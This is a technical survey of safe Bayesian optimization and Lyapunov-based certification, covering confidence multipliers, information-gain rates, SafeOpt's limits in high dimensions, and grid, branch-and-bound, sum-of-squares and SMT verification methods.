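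B therefore covers the error that would remain even if the data had no noise, and ln(1/δ) covers unlucky noise at a single setting. The γ term covers the learner's freedom to choose trials in response to earlier scores, and it makes the interval valid at all settings and in all rounds. Without it, β would be B + 3.0 for δ = 0.01, however long the run. The 1 in the formula is a technical allowance absent from the version in Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*.

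Srinivas and colleagues gave the first multiplier of this kind, √(2B² + 300γₙ ln³(n/δ)). With γₙ = 4.6, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, it exceeds 1,000, while the newer formula gives B + 4.5.

### The known rates

A linear kernel allows only linear functions, and its information gain grows like d ln n, where d is the number of inputs. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, γ grows as a power of n. Srinivas and colleagues proved a first upper bound on that power, which David Janz, David Burt and Javier González lowered in 2020. In the same year, Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, reached d/(2ν + d), up to logarithms. The difference is large for ν = 2.5, a common choice:

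| Bound on the exponent of n | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)), from 2009 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+2)), from 2020 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| d/(2ν + d), from 2020 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The proof of the last bound assumes that one constant bounds all of the kernel's eigenfunctions. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, note that, to their knowledge, nobody has verified this for the Matérn or squared-exponential kernels, and that some smooth kernels violate it. They prove the same exponent without the assumption, remove the leftover logarithm, and show that no slower rate is possible. For the squared-exponential kernel, they show the exact rate is (ln n)^(d+1)/(ln ln n)^d.

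Other kernels follow the same pattern. Lee and Javidi (2025), in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization*, consider kernels whose Fourier transform decays like the frequency to the power −(b + d), such as the Matérn kernel, for which b = 2ν. For b ≥ 2, they bound the exponent by d/(b + d), again up to logarithmic factors.

### Why dimension enters the exponent

Janz and colleagues obtain their upper bounds for the Matérn kernel by splitting it into a part of limited size and a small remainder.

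1. Lay a grid over the unit cube with M + 1 points along each axis, which makes (M + 1)^d points.
2. Write the kernel as K_M + R_M. The first part contains everything that the function's values at the grid points determine, so its rank is at most the number of grid points. The second part is the variance that would remain after noise-free measurements at all of them. Call its maximum ε_M².
3. Bound the number of features that n measurements can resolve (the degrees of freedom). K_M contributes at most its rank, and each measurement adds at most ε_M²/λ from the remainder. The total is at most of order M^d + nε_M²/λ.
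4. Pick the M that makes this total smallest.

The remaining variance ε_M² shrinks like M^(−2ν), so the two terms balance when M is about n^(1/(2ν+d)). Both terms are then of order n^(d/(2ν+d)). Integrating the degrees of freedom over noise levels gives the information gain, which grows at the same rate.

For the squared-exponential kernel, the remainder shrinks faster than exponentially, so M only has to be of order ln n/ln ln n. This gives (ln n/ln ln n)^d features. Each can contribute on the order of ln n to the information gain, which accounts for the extra factor of ln n in the rate.

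The dimension d enters in the first step, where the grid has M^d points. A smoother kernel allows a coarser grid, but the number of points at any given resolution still grows exponentially with d.

### What the hidden constants do

These rates omit factors that do not depend on n, even those that depend on d. The grid has (M + 1)^d points, but the rates use M^d. Their ratio can be as large as 2^d, which is about a million for 20 inputs.

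With ν = 2.5, 20 inputs and 10,000 measurements, the balance gives an M of only 1.4. Even the coarsest grid, the corners of the cube, has 1,048,576 points, about 100 times the number of measurements. Setting the constant in the rate to 1 gives an estimate of about 1,600 features, but the proof only guarantees the trivial limit of 10,000, one per measurement.

The squared-exponential rate is even less informative at this size. With a constant of 1 and 10,000 measurements, it gives an information gain of 159 for two inputs, 11,300 for five and 2 × 10¹³ for twenty. If the noise variance is 0.01, that many measurements cannot yield an information gain above 23,100, whatever the kernel. For twenty inputs, the rate does not fall below the number of measurements until there are about 5 × 10²⁴ of them. The statement by Srinivas and colleagues that the smoothness of this kernel "effectively combats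 the curse of dimensionality" is true in the limit, but no experiment on a machine will take enough measurements to get near that limit.

The constants also depend on the kernel's length scale. Halving the length scale in the Matérn balance multiplies the result by 2^(2νd/(2ν+d)). For ν = 2.5, that is a factor of 2.7 with two inputs, 5.7 with five and 16 with twenty. An exponent can therefore show how β grows over a long run, but it is not enough to calculate β for a particular run.

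### When the error bound stops shrinking

The formula for Iₙ limits the sum of the variances at the tried settings to a multiple of γₙ, so a typical standard deviation at those settings is of order √(γₙ/n). Multiplying by β, which is of order √γₙ, gives a confidence width of order γₙ/√n. This is the usual error bound for algorithms that choose each trial from the current intervals. For a Matérn kernel, the exponent of n in this bound is d/(2ν + d) − ½, so the bound shrinks as n grows only if d < 2ν.

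The table compares γₙ/√n with √(γₙ/n), which would be the bound if β did not grow, again for ν = 2.5.

| Inputs d | γₙ | γₙ/√n | √(γₙ/n) | Data needed to halve √(γₙ/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^0.29 | n^−0.21 | n^−0.36 | 7 times as much |
| 5 | n^0.5 | constant | n^−0.25 | 16 times as much |
| 20 | n^0.8 | n^0.3 | n^−0.1 | 1,024 times as much |

The quadrotor's kernel had ν = 3/2, so its bound would already stop shrinking at three inputs. Some proofs include further powers of γₙ, which makes the limit on dimension stricter. If γₙ³ must grow more slowly than n, then 3d < 2ν + d, which simplifies to d < ν. For ν = 2.5, this allows at most two inputs.

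With a valid β, the intervals are still correct, and every trial in the run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. But there is no longer a proof that the learner makes progress, because SafeOpt has to narrow its intervals to the tolerance ε before it can stop, and the bound no longer shows that it ever will.

### Ways to avoid the worst case

One remedy is to compute the confidence width from the data actually collected. The proof bounds the noise by the determinant for the inputs the learner tried, and γₙ is only an upper limit on that. A program can compute the determinant after each trial and use Iₙ in place of γₙ, as the DTF-GP bound does with its own features, without weakening the joint guarantee. A learner that stays in a small safe region tries highly correlated settings, so its Iₙ can be far below the worst case, as the first row of the 100-trial table illustrates. This advantage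 shrinks as the learner tries settings that are more spread out.

An engineer can also estimate γₙ before running any experiments on the machine. Srinivas and colleagues show that always picking the input with the largest variance yields at least 63 percent of the maximum information gain. The variance does not depend on the scores, so a program can simulate these picks and multiply their information gain by 1.58 to get an upper limit on γₙ. For a finite list of candidates, this replaces the unknown constants with a number.

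Another remedy is to choose trials without looking at the scores, which makes step 2 of the derivation valid. Vakili and colleagues (2021) analyse an algorithm that always measures where the variance is largest. Extending the single-setting interval to all settings adds only logarithmic terms, so the error is of order √(γₙ/n) up to logarithms and shrinks with more trials in any dimension. For a Matérn kernel, reaching an error of ε takes about (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) trials, which matches the known lower limit up to logarithms. A safe learner could follow this rule only in batches, as with the sparse models above, because its safe set depends on the scores.

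Averaging repeated trials can also eliminate γ. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) run each control policy Q times. Their theorem requires Q to be large enough to reduce the error of each average to about 1/√N, where N is the number of policies tried. The combined noise then stays within a fixed multiple of σ(x) regardless of how the program picks its trials, and the multipliers depend only on assumed norm bounds.

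Trying N policies on a system with p state coordinates requires Q runs of each policy, where Q is N^((2ν+p)/(2ν−p)) up to constants and logarithms. With p = 4 and ν = 7, trying 1,000 policies would take about 250,000 runs of each. The number of policies needed to reach a given uncertainty has nearly the same form as (1/ε)^(2+d/ν), so the dimension is in its exponent too. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane, with two control parameters.

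A better proof cannot, in general, remove γ from β without a change to the algorithm. Tor Lattimore showed this in 2023 for a continuous-time version of the problem, on a domain that grows with n. Hu and Simchi-Levi showed it for the ordinary version in November 2026. They construct a kernel with only two inputs, one linear and one periodic, and a rule for choosing trials from earlier results. With probability at least 6/11, the error at a point fixed in advance is then at least a constant times (B + √γₙ) standard deviations, in unit-noise form. No multiplier that grows more slowly can therefore be valid for every kernel and every way of choosing trials. It is still unknown whether a better proof could remove γ for the Matérn and squared-exponential kernels, the ones engineers use.

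Dimension would still matter even if β were constant. Ma and Scarlett (2026) prove in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* that, for every non-constant continuous kernel on a bounded, closed domain, any algorithm's trials in the worst case fall short of the best setting by an average of at least order √(γₙ/(n ln n)). Better intervals can therefore improve the γₙ/√n bound by at most a factor of about √γₙ. With 20 inputs, that improvement still leaves the figures in the last row of the table.

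### Fixing the multiplier at 2

Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided these calculations in the quadrotor and pendulum experiments by fixing β at 2. The resulting guarantee depends on the assumptions about f.

In the favourable, Bayesian case, f is a random draw from the GP with the correct kernel, and the noise is Gaussian. After any set of measurements, f(x) then has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), however the program chose its trials. At any single step, a setting whose lower bound at β = 2 is above the safety threshold has at most a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe.

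A joint guarantee under the same assumption needs a larger multiplier, though not one that contains γ. For a finite set D of candidates, Srinivas and colleagues use

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\delta}\right)}$$

With the quadrotor's 10,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, this is 6.2 in round 30. A grid with 100 points along each of 20 axes raises it only to 14.3, because the number of candidates enters through a logarithm. However, the bound assumes that the function is drawn from the GP prior. Its probability is therefore over functions as well as noise, and it need not hold for one particular machine. The assumption is also incompatible with a norm bound, since a draw from a GP with one of these kernels has infinite RKHS norm almost surely.

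If f is instead a fixed function with norm at most B, a multiplier of 2 guarantees very little. With B = 1, step 1 of the derivation uses up half the multiplier. The remaining 1 limits the failure probability at a single setting to 61 percent, and only if the trial locations do not depend on the noise. With B = 2 or more, nothing is left for the noise, and Jagdt and colleagues used B = 20 for their pendulum.

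The habit comes partly from ordinary optimization, where a small multiplier often works better. In a test with 1,000 candidates, Srinivas and colleagues improved their algorithm by dividing β² by 5. At the end of the 1,000 rounds, this makes β 3.1 instead of 6.9. In ordinary optimization, an interval that is too narrow leads at worst to a mediocre setting.

For a Lyapunov certificate, the 2.3 percent applies to each state separately, so a certified region may still contain states from which the Lyapunov function rises.

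## Why the safe set is hard to enlarge in many dimensions

A valid confidence interval can certify a setting, but the learner still has to find new settings close enough to those already classified as safe. SafeOpt looks for them in a finite list of candidates. A list of moderate length nearly always contains a candidate close enough when there are two parameters, but usually contains none when there are ten.

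### How far one safe trial reaches

Under SafeOpt's rule for enlarging the safe set, a setting x whose lower bound clears the threshold by a margin m certifies every setting within m/L of it, where L is the Lipschitz constant, or slope limit. This region is a ball, and its volume with d parameters is

$$V = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\left(\frac{m}{L}\right)^d$$

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The table uses a radius of 0.1 and a ball that lies entirely inside a cube with sides of length 1.

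| Parameters d | Share of the cube inside the ball | Expected hits from a million random candidates | Share of the ball within 90% of its radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 31,416 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 4,189 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.0053% | 53 | 59% |
| 10 | 2.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00026 | 35% |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵⁷ | 0.5% |

With ten parameters, the chance that any of the million candidates falls inside the ball is about 1 in 3,900. A regular grid with neighbouring points 0.1 apart would also be impractical, because it needs 11 values per axis, or 26 billion points in ten dimensions. A million points allow only four values per axis, spaced a third of the cube's width apart.

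The last column matters because the certificate weakens toward the edge of the ball. At a fraction ρ of the radius, the guaranteed margin is m(1 − ρ), and its average over the ball is m/(d + 1). With two parameters, the margin at a random setting in the ball is on average a third of the original. With 50, it is 2 percent, so almost nothing new can be certified from that setting until the learner runs a trial there. A good score in that trial restores the margin, and the next ball can then be as large as the first.

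### A smaller share of space is not a smaller region

A ball of radius 0.1 allows any single parameter to change by 0.1, whether there are two parameters or fifty. Its share of the unit cube falls as the number of parameters grows because the cube becomes much larger. The distance between the cube's opposite corners is √d for d parameters, which is 1.4 for two and 7.1 for fifty.

A test function from Fiedler and colleagues' paper, f(x) = exp(−4‖x‖²), illustrates the difference. It has a single peak of height 1, and its steepest slope is 1.72 in any number of dimensions. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, the measurements have no noise, and the learner starts where the score is 0.4. The first ball has a radius of 0.12. If the learner moves straight toward the peak, the next two balls have radii of 0.23 and 0.43, and the third trial reaches the peak. The calculation is the same in two dimensions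 and in fifty, but in fifty the difficulty is finding the direction of the peak.

The certified region can also shrink in absolute terms, for example when the slope limit L grows with the number of parameters d. If each parameter on its own can change the score by up to 1 per unit, L is √d for straight-line distance. With a margin of 0.1, the radius then falls from 0.1 with one parameter to 0.032 with ten. Part of this loss is avoidable because the theorem of Sui and colleagues allows any measure of distance. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the parameters, L stays at 1 and the learner can again move 0.1 along any one axis.

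The other cause is a wider confidence interval, which reduces m. In the earlier example with one measured score of 2, the GP certified settings up to about 0.6 length scales away when β was 2. With a β of 5, that distance falls to 0.24. Fiedler and colleagues observed the effect on functions with only one input. SafeOpt failed to get started in 30 percent of runs when they computed β from the true norm bound, and in 68 percent when they doubled the bound. With β fixed at 2, it failed to get started in 2 percent of runs, but that setting produced the unsafe trials. A finer list of candidates would not fix this, because the certified region is too small.

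### How a finite list stops the growth

SafeOpt adds a setting to the safe set only if the setting is on its list of candidates. If no other candidate lies within m/L of the safe seed, the safe set does not grow. If the larger ball that the seed's upper bound would allow also contains no other candidate, there are no expanders. SafeOpt then measures the seed repeatedly until the seed's interval is narrower than the tolerance ε, and stops.

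This outcome is consistent with SafeOpt's theorem, which covers only "reachable" settings, those connected to the seed by a chain of short steps between candidates. On a sparse list, the seed may be the only reachable candidate. The algorithm then satisfies both halves of the guarantee by returning the seed, even though it has found no improvement.

A denser list restores the chain but makes the guarantee slower to take effect. Let R be the set of candidates that a learner could reach from the seed if it knew the scores of safe settings exactly. Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt finds a near-optimal setting by the first round t that satisfies

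$$\frac{t}{\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t} \ge \frac{8}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}\cdot\frac{|R|+1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where λ is the noise variance and |R| is the number of candidates in R. The factor |R| + 1 comes from the way the proof divides the run into stages. Within a stage the safe set does not change, and the intervals of the expanders and potential maximizers shrink until they are narrower than ε. At that point the safe set either grows or is complete. In the worst case it grows by one candidate per stage, so the number of stages is about the number of reachable candidates.

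With ten values per parameter, |R| can be as large as 10^d. If the noise variance is 0.01, ε is 0.1 and β²γ is 1, which is very generous, the bound is about 17,000 rounds for two parameters, 170,000 for three and 1.7 trillion for ten. The proof for the version that certifies settings directly from their own lower bounds replaces |R| + 1 with the length of the whole list. Real runs are much shorter than these limits. Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt for 100 rounds on a grid of 2,500 candidates, and on average it came closer to the best reachable score than a simpler safe method did.

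Each round also takes more computation when the list of candidates is longer. A direct implementation finds the expanders by comparing every safe candidate with every uncertified one. With a million candidates, half of them safe, that is 250 billion pairs.

### Where users meet the limit

In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) wrote that the list of candidates makes SafeOpt "difficult to apply even with d>3", and they searched along one line at a time instead. Fiedler and colleagues cite them for the same limit. The limit is a rule of thumb about grids, and SafeOpt can handle more inputs if the problem already comes with a short list of candidates. For example, the spinal-cord data had four inputs and contained 126 distinct electrode configurations. In the film test, which had 20 features, the candidates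 were the films a user had already rated.

Without such a list, SafeOpt can fail to expand the safe set beyond the initial points. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) report this in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* for a synthetic problem with 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 40. They suggest that sparse candidates can already cause the same failure above ten parameters.

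Even when the safe set grows, the learner uses up trials on its boundary. In a grid with ten points per axis, 36 percent of the points are on the outer surface in two dimensions and 89 percent in ten. Most of that surface is far from the best setting. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) found that exploring for its own sake already hurt SafeOpt's performance more with two inputs than with one, because SafeOpt tested more boundary points that were irrelevant to the optimum.

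### Letting a swarm look for candidates

In 2017, Rikky Duivenvoorden and colleagues replaced the grid with particle swarm optimization, in which a group of points moves through a continuous space, each drawn toward the best places that it and the others have found. Their method is called SwarmSafeOpt or SafeOptSwarm. According to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021), the particles start from positions based on the current safe set. A position counts as safe if its lower confidence bound is above the threshold. After each search, the method adds the positions it found to the safe set if they are far enough from those already there.

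The particles start at certified settings, so the search doesn't depend on their landing in a tiny ball by chance. The number of GP predictions depends on the number of particles and steps, and the method doesn't need a grid, whose size would grow as 10^d in d dimensions.

Fiedler and colleagues call the method's safety guarantees heuristic, which is accurate when β is a fixed number. However, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) show in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the joint guarantee also holds in continuous spaces, so with a valid β the certificate holds whether a grid or a swarm found the setting. The swarm still loses the exploration guarantee, because it can miss settings that it could have certified.

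Bottero and colleagues recover that guarantee without a grid. In each round, their method chooses a safe setting x and any other setting z so that a measurement at x gives the most information about whether z is safe. They prove that, with high probability, the safe set eventually includes everything reachable from the seed under their definition. However, finding the best pair (x, z) requires a search over 2d numbers with many local optima, and the proof assumes that this search succeeds.

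### Searching inside the balls

Fiedler and colleagues' LoS-GP-UCB ("Lipschitz-only safe GP-UCB") requires a slope limit L and a bound E on the size of the measurement noise. If a trial at x gives a score y, the true score there is at least y − E, so every setting within (y − E − h)/L of x is safe, where h is the threshold. The safe set is the union of these balls and the initial safe set.

In each round, the algorithm searches every ball for the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + βσ. It starts a gradient-based search from several points in each ball and then tries the best setting it finds. After 100 trials there are about 100 balls, whatever the number of parameters, and a computer can search them in parallel.

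The safety guarantee is stronger than SafeOpt's in one respect, because every trial is certain to be safe if L and E are correct, with no failure probability δ. The GP is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel or a β of 2 cannot cause an unsafe trial. The information gain also does not affect the size of the balls. However, repeated trials at one setting cannot average out the noise, because each ball depends on a single score. The method also has no exploration guarantee, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that their closely related grid-based method can fail to explore properly in some cases, though they never observed this.

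In tests on functions with one input, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than that grid-based method and better than SafeOpt with a valid β. The team then ran it on standard test functions with two and six inputs and on the ten-input version of exp(−4‖x‖²), starting from a score of 0.4. They repeated each 100-trial run 100 times. In these larger tests they compared it only with random search, so the results do not show how it ranks against other safe methods in ten dimensions. The team obtained L by evaluating the test functions on a fine grid, which an engineer cannot do on a machine with unsafe settings. The guarantee no longer holds if L is too low, and every ball becomes ten times smaller if L is ten times too high.

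### Watching the trial and stepping in

All of these methods certify a setting before trying it, and none can cross a gap between two safe regions. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) tries uncertified controllers under supervision, with a known safe controller ready to take over. It also explores the machine's states on a grid, which limits it to about three state coordinates. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes that grid.

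1. Run SafeOpt on the controller's parameters. During every trial, store each measured state together with the controller that was running. If that controller kept the machine safe from this state onward once, it will do so again, because the machine's future depends only on its present state and the controller.
2. Choose the uncertified parameters with the widest confidence interval and start a trial with them.
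3. At each measurement of the state x, look for a stored controller a and state x_s with ℓ(a) ≥ L_x(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ). Here ℓ(a) is the controller's certified margin, L_x limits how fast safety changes with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement.
4. If there is no such pair, switch to the stored controller with the largest remaining margin. If the trial ends without a switch, add its parameters to the safe set and return to step 1.

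Step 3 uses the same ball as before, but in the space of states. If a stored controller has a margin of 10 centimetres, L_x is 1 and the robot can move 1 centimetre between measurements, the trial may continue anywhere within 9 centimetres of the stored state. The trial begins at a stored state, so it starts inside a ball. Adding state coordinates makes each distance calculation only slightly longer.

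The method keeps SafeOpt's joint guarantee and extends it to the supervised trials. It requires access to the state during the trial, known values of L_x and Ξ, and a safety limit that applies to each state separately, such as distance from a wall, rather than to a total over the trial, such as wear. The method finds the best safe controller only if the supervised trials make it reachable.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints, first in simulation.

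| Task | Tuned parameters | State coordinates | Runs × trials | Safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position (simulated) | 2 | 6 | 20 × 200 | 99.9% |
| Follow a path (simulated) | 4 | 7 | 20 × 200 | 100% |
| Follow a path near a wall (real arm) | 3 | 6 | 3 × 50 | 100% |

In the first task, SafeOpt stayed in the region around its seed and barely improved on the initial controller. GoSafeOpt reached a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best score found by an exhaustive grid search. Its few failures happened in step 1, the ordinary SafeOpt stage. In the second task, a method that only discourages unsafe trials reached a similar score but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

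On the real arm, GoSafeOpt found a better controller than SafeOptSwarm, and it tracked the path more closely than the manufacturer's settings. By the calculation used for the quadrotor's 30 flights, 150 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2 percent per trial. The theorem does not justify a lower figure, because the experiments used a fixed β (4, according to Fiedler and colleagues) and the team chose the other constants with the help of a simulator.

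The "high-dimensional" systems in the paper have many state dimensions, and Sukhija and colleagues leave problems with many tuned parameters to other methods. GoSafeOpt still chooses parameters from a finite list. A gap in the list no longer stops the safe set from growing, because step 2 can select a candidate at any distance from the set. But each uncertified candidate may need its own experiment, and with ten parameters a good safe region can easily lie between the candidates.

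## Checking a Lyapunov condition, on a grid and without one

Unlike SafeOpt's certificates, a Lyapunov certificate requires a proof that the Lyapunov function v decreases from every state in a region, even when the model of the machine is perfect. The region contains infinitely many states and a computer can test only finitely many, so the proof also requires an argument that covers the states in between. The simplest argument uses a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. Most of the alternatives delay this growth, and a few avoid it by assuming more about the system or by proving less.

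### A grid with a margin

Berkenkamp and colleagues use a grid in their 2017 paper, the one with the simulated pendulum. Every state in the region has to lie within a distance τ of a grid point, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates (the 1-norm). Let u(x) be the upper confidence limit on the value of v one step after state x. The theorem requires that at every grid point in the set v ≤ c,

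$$u(x) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, v decreases from every state in the set, on the grid or off it, and the set is a region of attraction.

The constants limit how much can change between a grid point and a state at most τ away.

1. The value of v changes by at most L_v τ, where L_v is the slope limit of v.
2. The policy's action changes by at most L_π τ, so the state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ.
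3. The next state changes by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, where L_f is the slope limit of the dynamics.
4. The value of v at the next state therefore changes by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ.

The amounts from steps 1 and 4 add up to L_Δv τ. If v falls by more than this sum at a grid point, it also falls at every state within τ of that point.

This margin can be much larger than necessary. In one example, each coordinate xᵢ of a machine's state becomes xᵢ + 0.1uᵢ after one step, the policy is uᵢ = −0.5xᵢ, and v is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Every step shrinks v by 5 percent. The slope limits are L_v = 1, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so L_Δv is 2.5, and for τ = 0.01 the margin is 0.025. A state passes only if 5 percent of v exceeds 0.025, so v must be above 0.5. Every state closer to the target fails, although the model is exact and the machine is stable. This happens because L_Δv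 adds up worst cases that cannot occur together. The actual one-step change in v is −0.05v, which varies 50 times more slowly than L_Δv allows.

Since v cannot be negative, no state with v(x) ≤ L_Δv τ can pass, so a finer grid shrinks the set of failing states but never eliminates it. The method relies on the initial policy to handle a small set around the target, and most of the alternatives below also treat that neighbourhood separately.

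### How many grid points

On a regular grid with spacing s in d dimensions, the centre of a cell is ds/2 from the nearest grid point in the 1-norm. A τ of 0.01 therefore requires a spacing of 0.02/d, or 50d points along each side of a unit cube.

| State coordinates | Points per axis | Points in total | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 27 minutes |
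| 6 | 300 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 23 years |
| 12 | 600 | 2 × 10³³ | 7 × 10¹⁹ years |

A full quadrotor model usually has twelve state coordinates (position, orientation and their rates of change). Even the best arrangement of points would need at least 10²⁹ of them in twelve dimensions, because the states within τ of a given point fill a volume of only (2τ)^d/d!. In the toy example, certifying states down to v = 0.05 requires τ = 0.001, which multiplies every count by 10^d.

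### What the pendulum run did

The pendulum has two state coordinates, so the grid was affordable. Each round of the algorithm had four steps.

1. Adjust the policy network by gradient descent to lower the predicted cost, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point in the set v ≤ c passes the check.
3. Among the states in that set and the available actions, keep the pairs whose worst-case next state is still in the set. Use the current policy to drive the pendulum to the most uncertain of these pairs, and measure the result.
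4. Add the measurement to the GP.

For v, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the total future cost under the policy, which falls at every step by that step's cost. They also replaced the global L_v with local limits on v's slope. This keeps the guarantee and reduces the margin wherever v is flat, so the certified region grew much faster. If a policy update shrinks the region, the algorithm can return to the previous policy, which remains certified.

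This practical version gives up the paper's exploration guarantee, which applies to an idealized algorithm. That algorithm certifies everything it could hope to reach, up to a tolerance ε, by the first round n that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n} \ge \frac{8\,q\,(|R|+1)}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)\,L_v^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where q is the number of state coordinates, λ is the noise variance and |R| is the number of reachable pairs of grid states and grid actions. The bound has the same form as SafeOpt's, but |R| now counts pairs. With 10,000 grid states and 100 possible torques, |R| can be a million. If λ is 0.01, ε is 0.1, L_v is 1 and β²γ is 1, the bound is about 350 million measurements, or 200 days of data at 20 steps per second. The simulated run used 50 measurements, which shows how loose the bound is.

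The paper acknowledges that a check on a grid "suffers from the curse of dimensionality" and suggests an adaptive grid for larger systems. It also notes that the check need not run in real time, because the machine can keep using a policy that is already certified while the computer checks the next one.

### Splitting only the boxes that fail

An adaptive grid starts with one large box. The program computes a guaranteed lower bound on the decrease of v anywhere in the box. If that bound is positive, the whole box is certified. Otherwise the program cuts the box in two along its longest side and repeats the calculation for each half. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, uses small boxes only where the decrease is slight and discards boxes that lie entirely outside the region.

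How many boxes the procedure needs depends on how tight the lower limit is. Let Φ be the function that has to be positive, m the centre of a box and w the vector of its half-widths. A limit based on the slope alone is Φ(m) − K‖w‖, where K is the largest slope of Φ anywhere. Using the actual gradient at the centre gives

$$\Phi(x) \ge \Phi(m) - |\nabla\Phi(m)|^\top w - \tfrac12 H\|w\|^2$$

where H limits the curvature. The error in this second limit shrinks with the square of the box size, so much larger boxes suffice. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove worst-case limits on the number of boxes for both versions. For a unit cube, a tolerance of 0.01 on Φ, and K and H equal to 1, the limits are as follows, up to a constant factor.

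| State coordinates | Boxes, using slope only | Boxes, using gradient and curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁴ | 200 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁵ |
| 6 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 8 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 12 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

In the worst case, an adaptive grid that uses only slopes needs almost as many boxes as a fixed one. Using curvature too roughly halves the exponent in the number of boxes, so the same number can cover nearly twice as many dimensions. Wei and colleagues report that the slope-only version became intractable in their tests.

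### Sum-of-squares programs

If the dynamics and v are both polynomials, algebra can replace the search through boxes. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals (x − y)² + x². To prove that v decreases wherever v ≤ c, it is enough to find two sums of squares, s₀ and s₁, such that

$$-\dot v(x) = s_0(x) + s_1(x)\,(c - v(x))$$

where v̇ is the rate of change of v along the machine's motion. Inside the region c − v is not negative, so the right-hand side cannot be negative either. A small extra term makes the decrease strict.

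The search for s₀ and s₁ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem with reliable solvers. Each sum of squares takes the form zᵀQz, where z lists all products of the coordinates up to some degree and Q is a matrix without negative eigenvalues. If v has degree four and the dynamics are cubic, z goes up to degree three and has 10 entries for two state coordinates, 1,771 for 20 and 23,426 for 50. The growth is polynomial for a fixed degree, but with 20 coordinates Q already has 1.6 million distinct entries.

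Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, ran several verification methods on linear systems of increasing size, with a limit of ten minutes per task. Sum-of-squares programming reached 20 dimensions. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional system, it certified 95 percent of the true region of attraction. Sparse versions of the method replace its large matrix with several small ones, using the fact that many coordinates never interact.

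The restriction to polynomials is a problem for learned models. A GP's prediction is a weighted sum of kernel functions, and the usual kernels are not polynomials. Using the method would therefore require approximating the prediction with a polynomial and accounting for the approximation error. Also, some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not mean that the machine is unstable.

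### Neural Lyapunov functions and logic solvers

The choice of v limits the region that any of these methods can certify. In 2018 Spencer Richards, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause trained a neural network to serve as v, so that the set v ≤ c could take the shape of the true region of attraction. They designed the network to be positive everywhere except at the target. But they checked the decrease with slope limits. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) note in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* that this makes the conditions conservative and restricts how far the method scales.

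Later work often uses an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions. Here the conditions are that x lies in the region and that v does not decrease at x. If the solver shows that no such x exists, it has proved that v decreases throughout the region. These papers use dReal, which splits the region into boxes and computes intervals of possible values on each. dReal tolerates a small numerical error, so it may report a violation where none exists, but its proofs are still valid.

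Bechihi and Kapnopoulos trained a network with 512 hidden units on a 50-by-50 grid of states. They placed a box around each grid point that seemed to belong to the region of attraction, and ran dReal on all the boxes in parallel. Whenever dReal found a violation, they removed that point and every point with a higher v. Near the target, v and its rate of change are both almost zero, so a small numerical error can give the wrong sign. They therefore added a quadratic term to the network, chosen so that a hand-derived formula proves that v decreases in a small ball around the target, and dReal only had to check the states outside the ball. Both of their examples have two state coordinates. With six coordinates, 50 points per axis would require 16 billion boxes.

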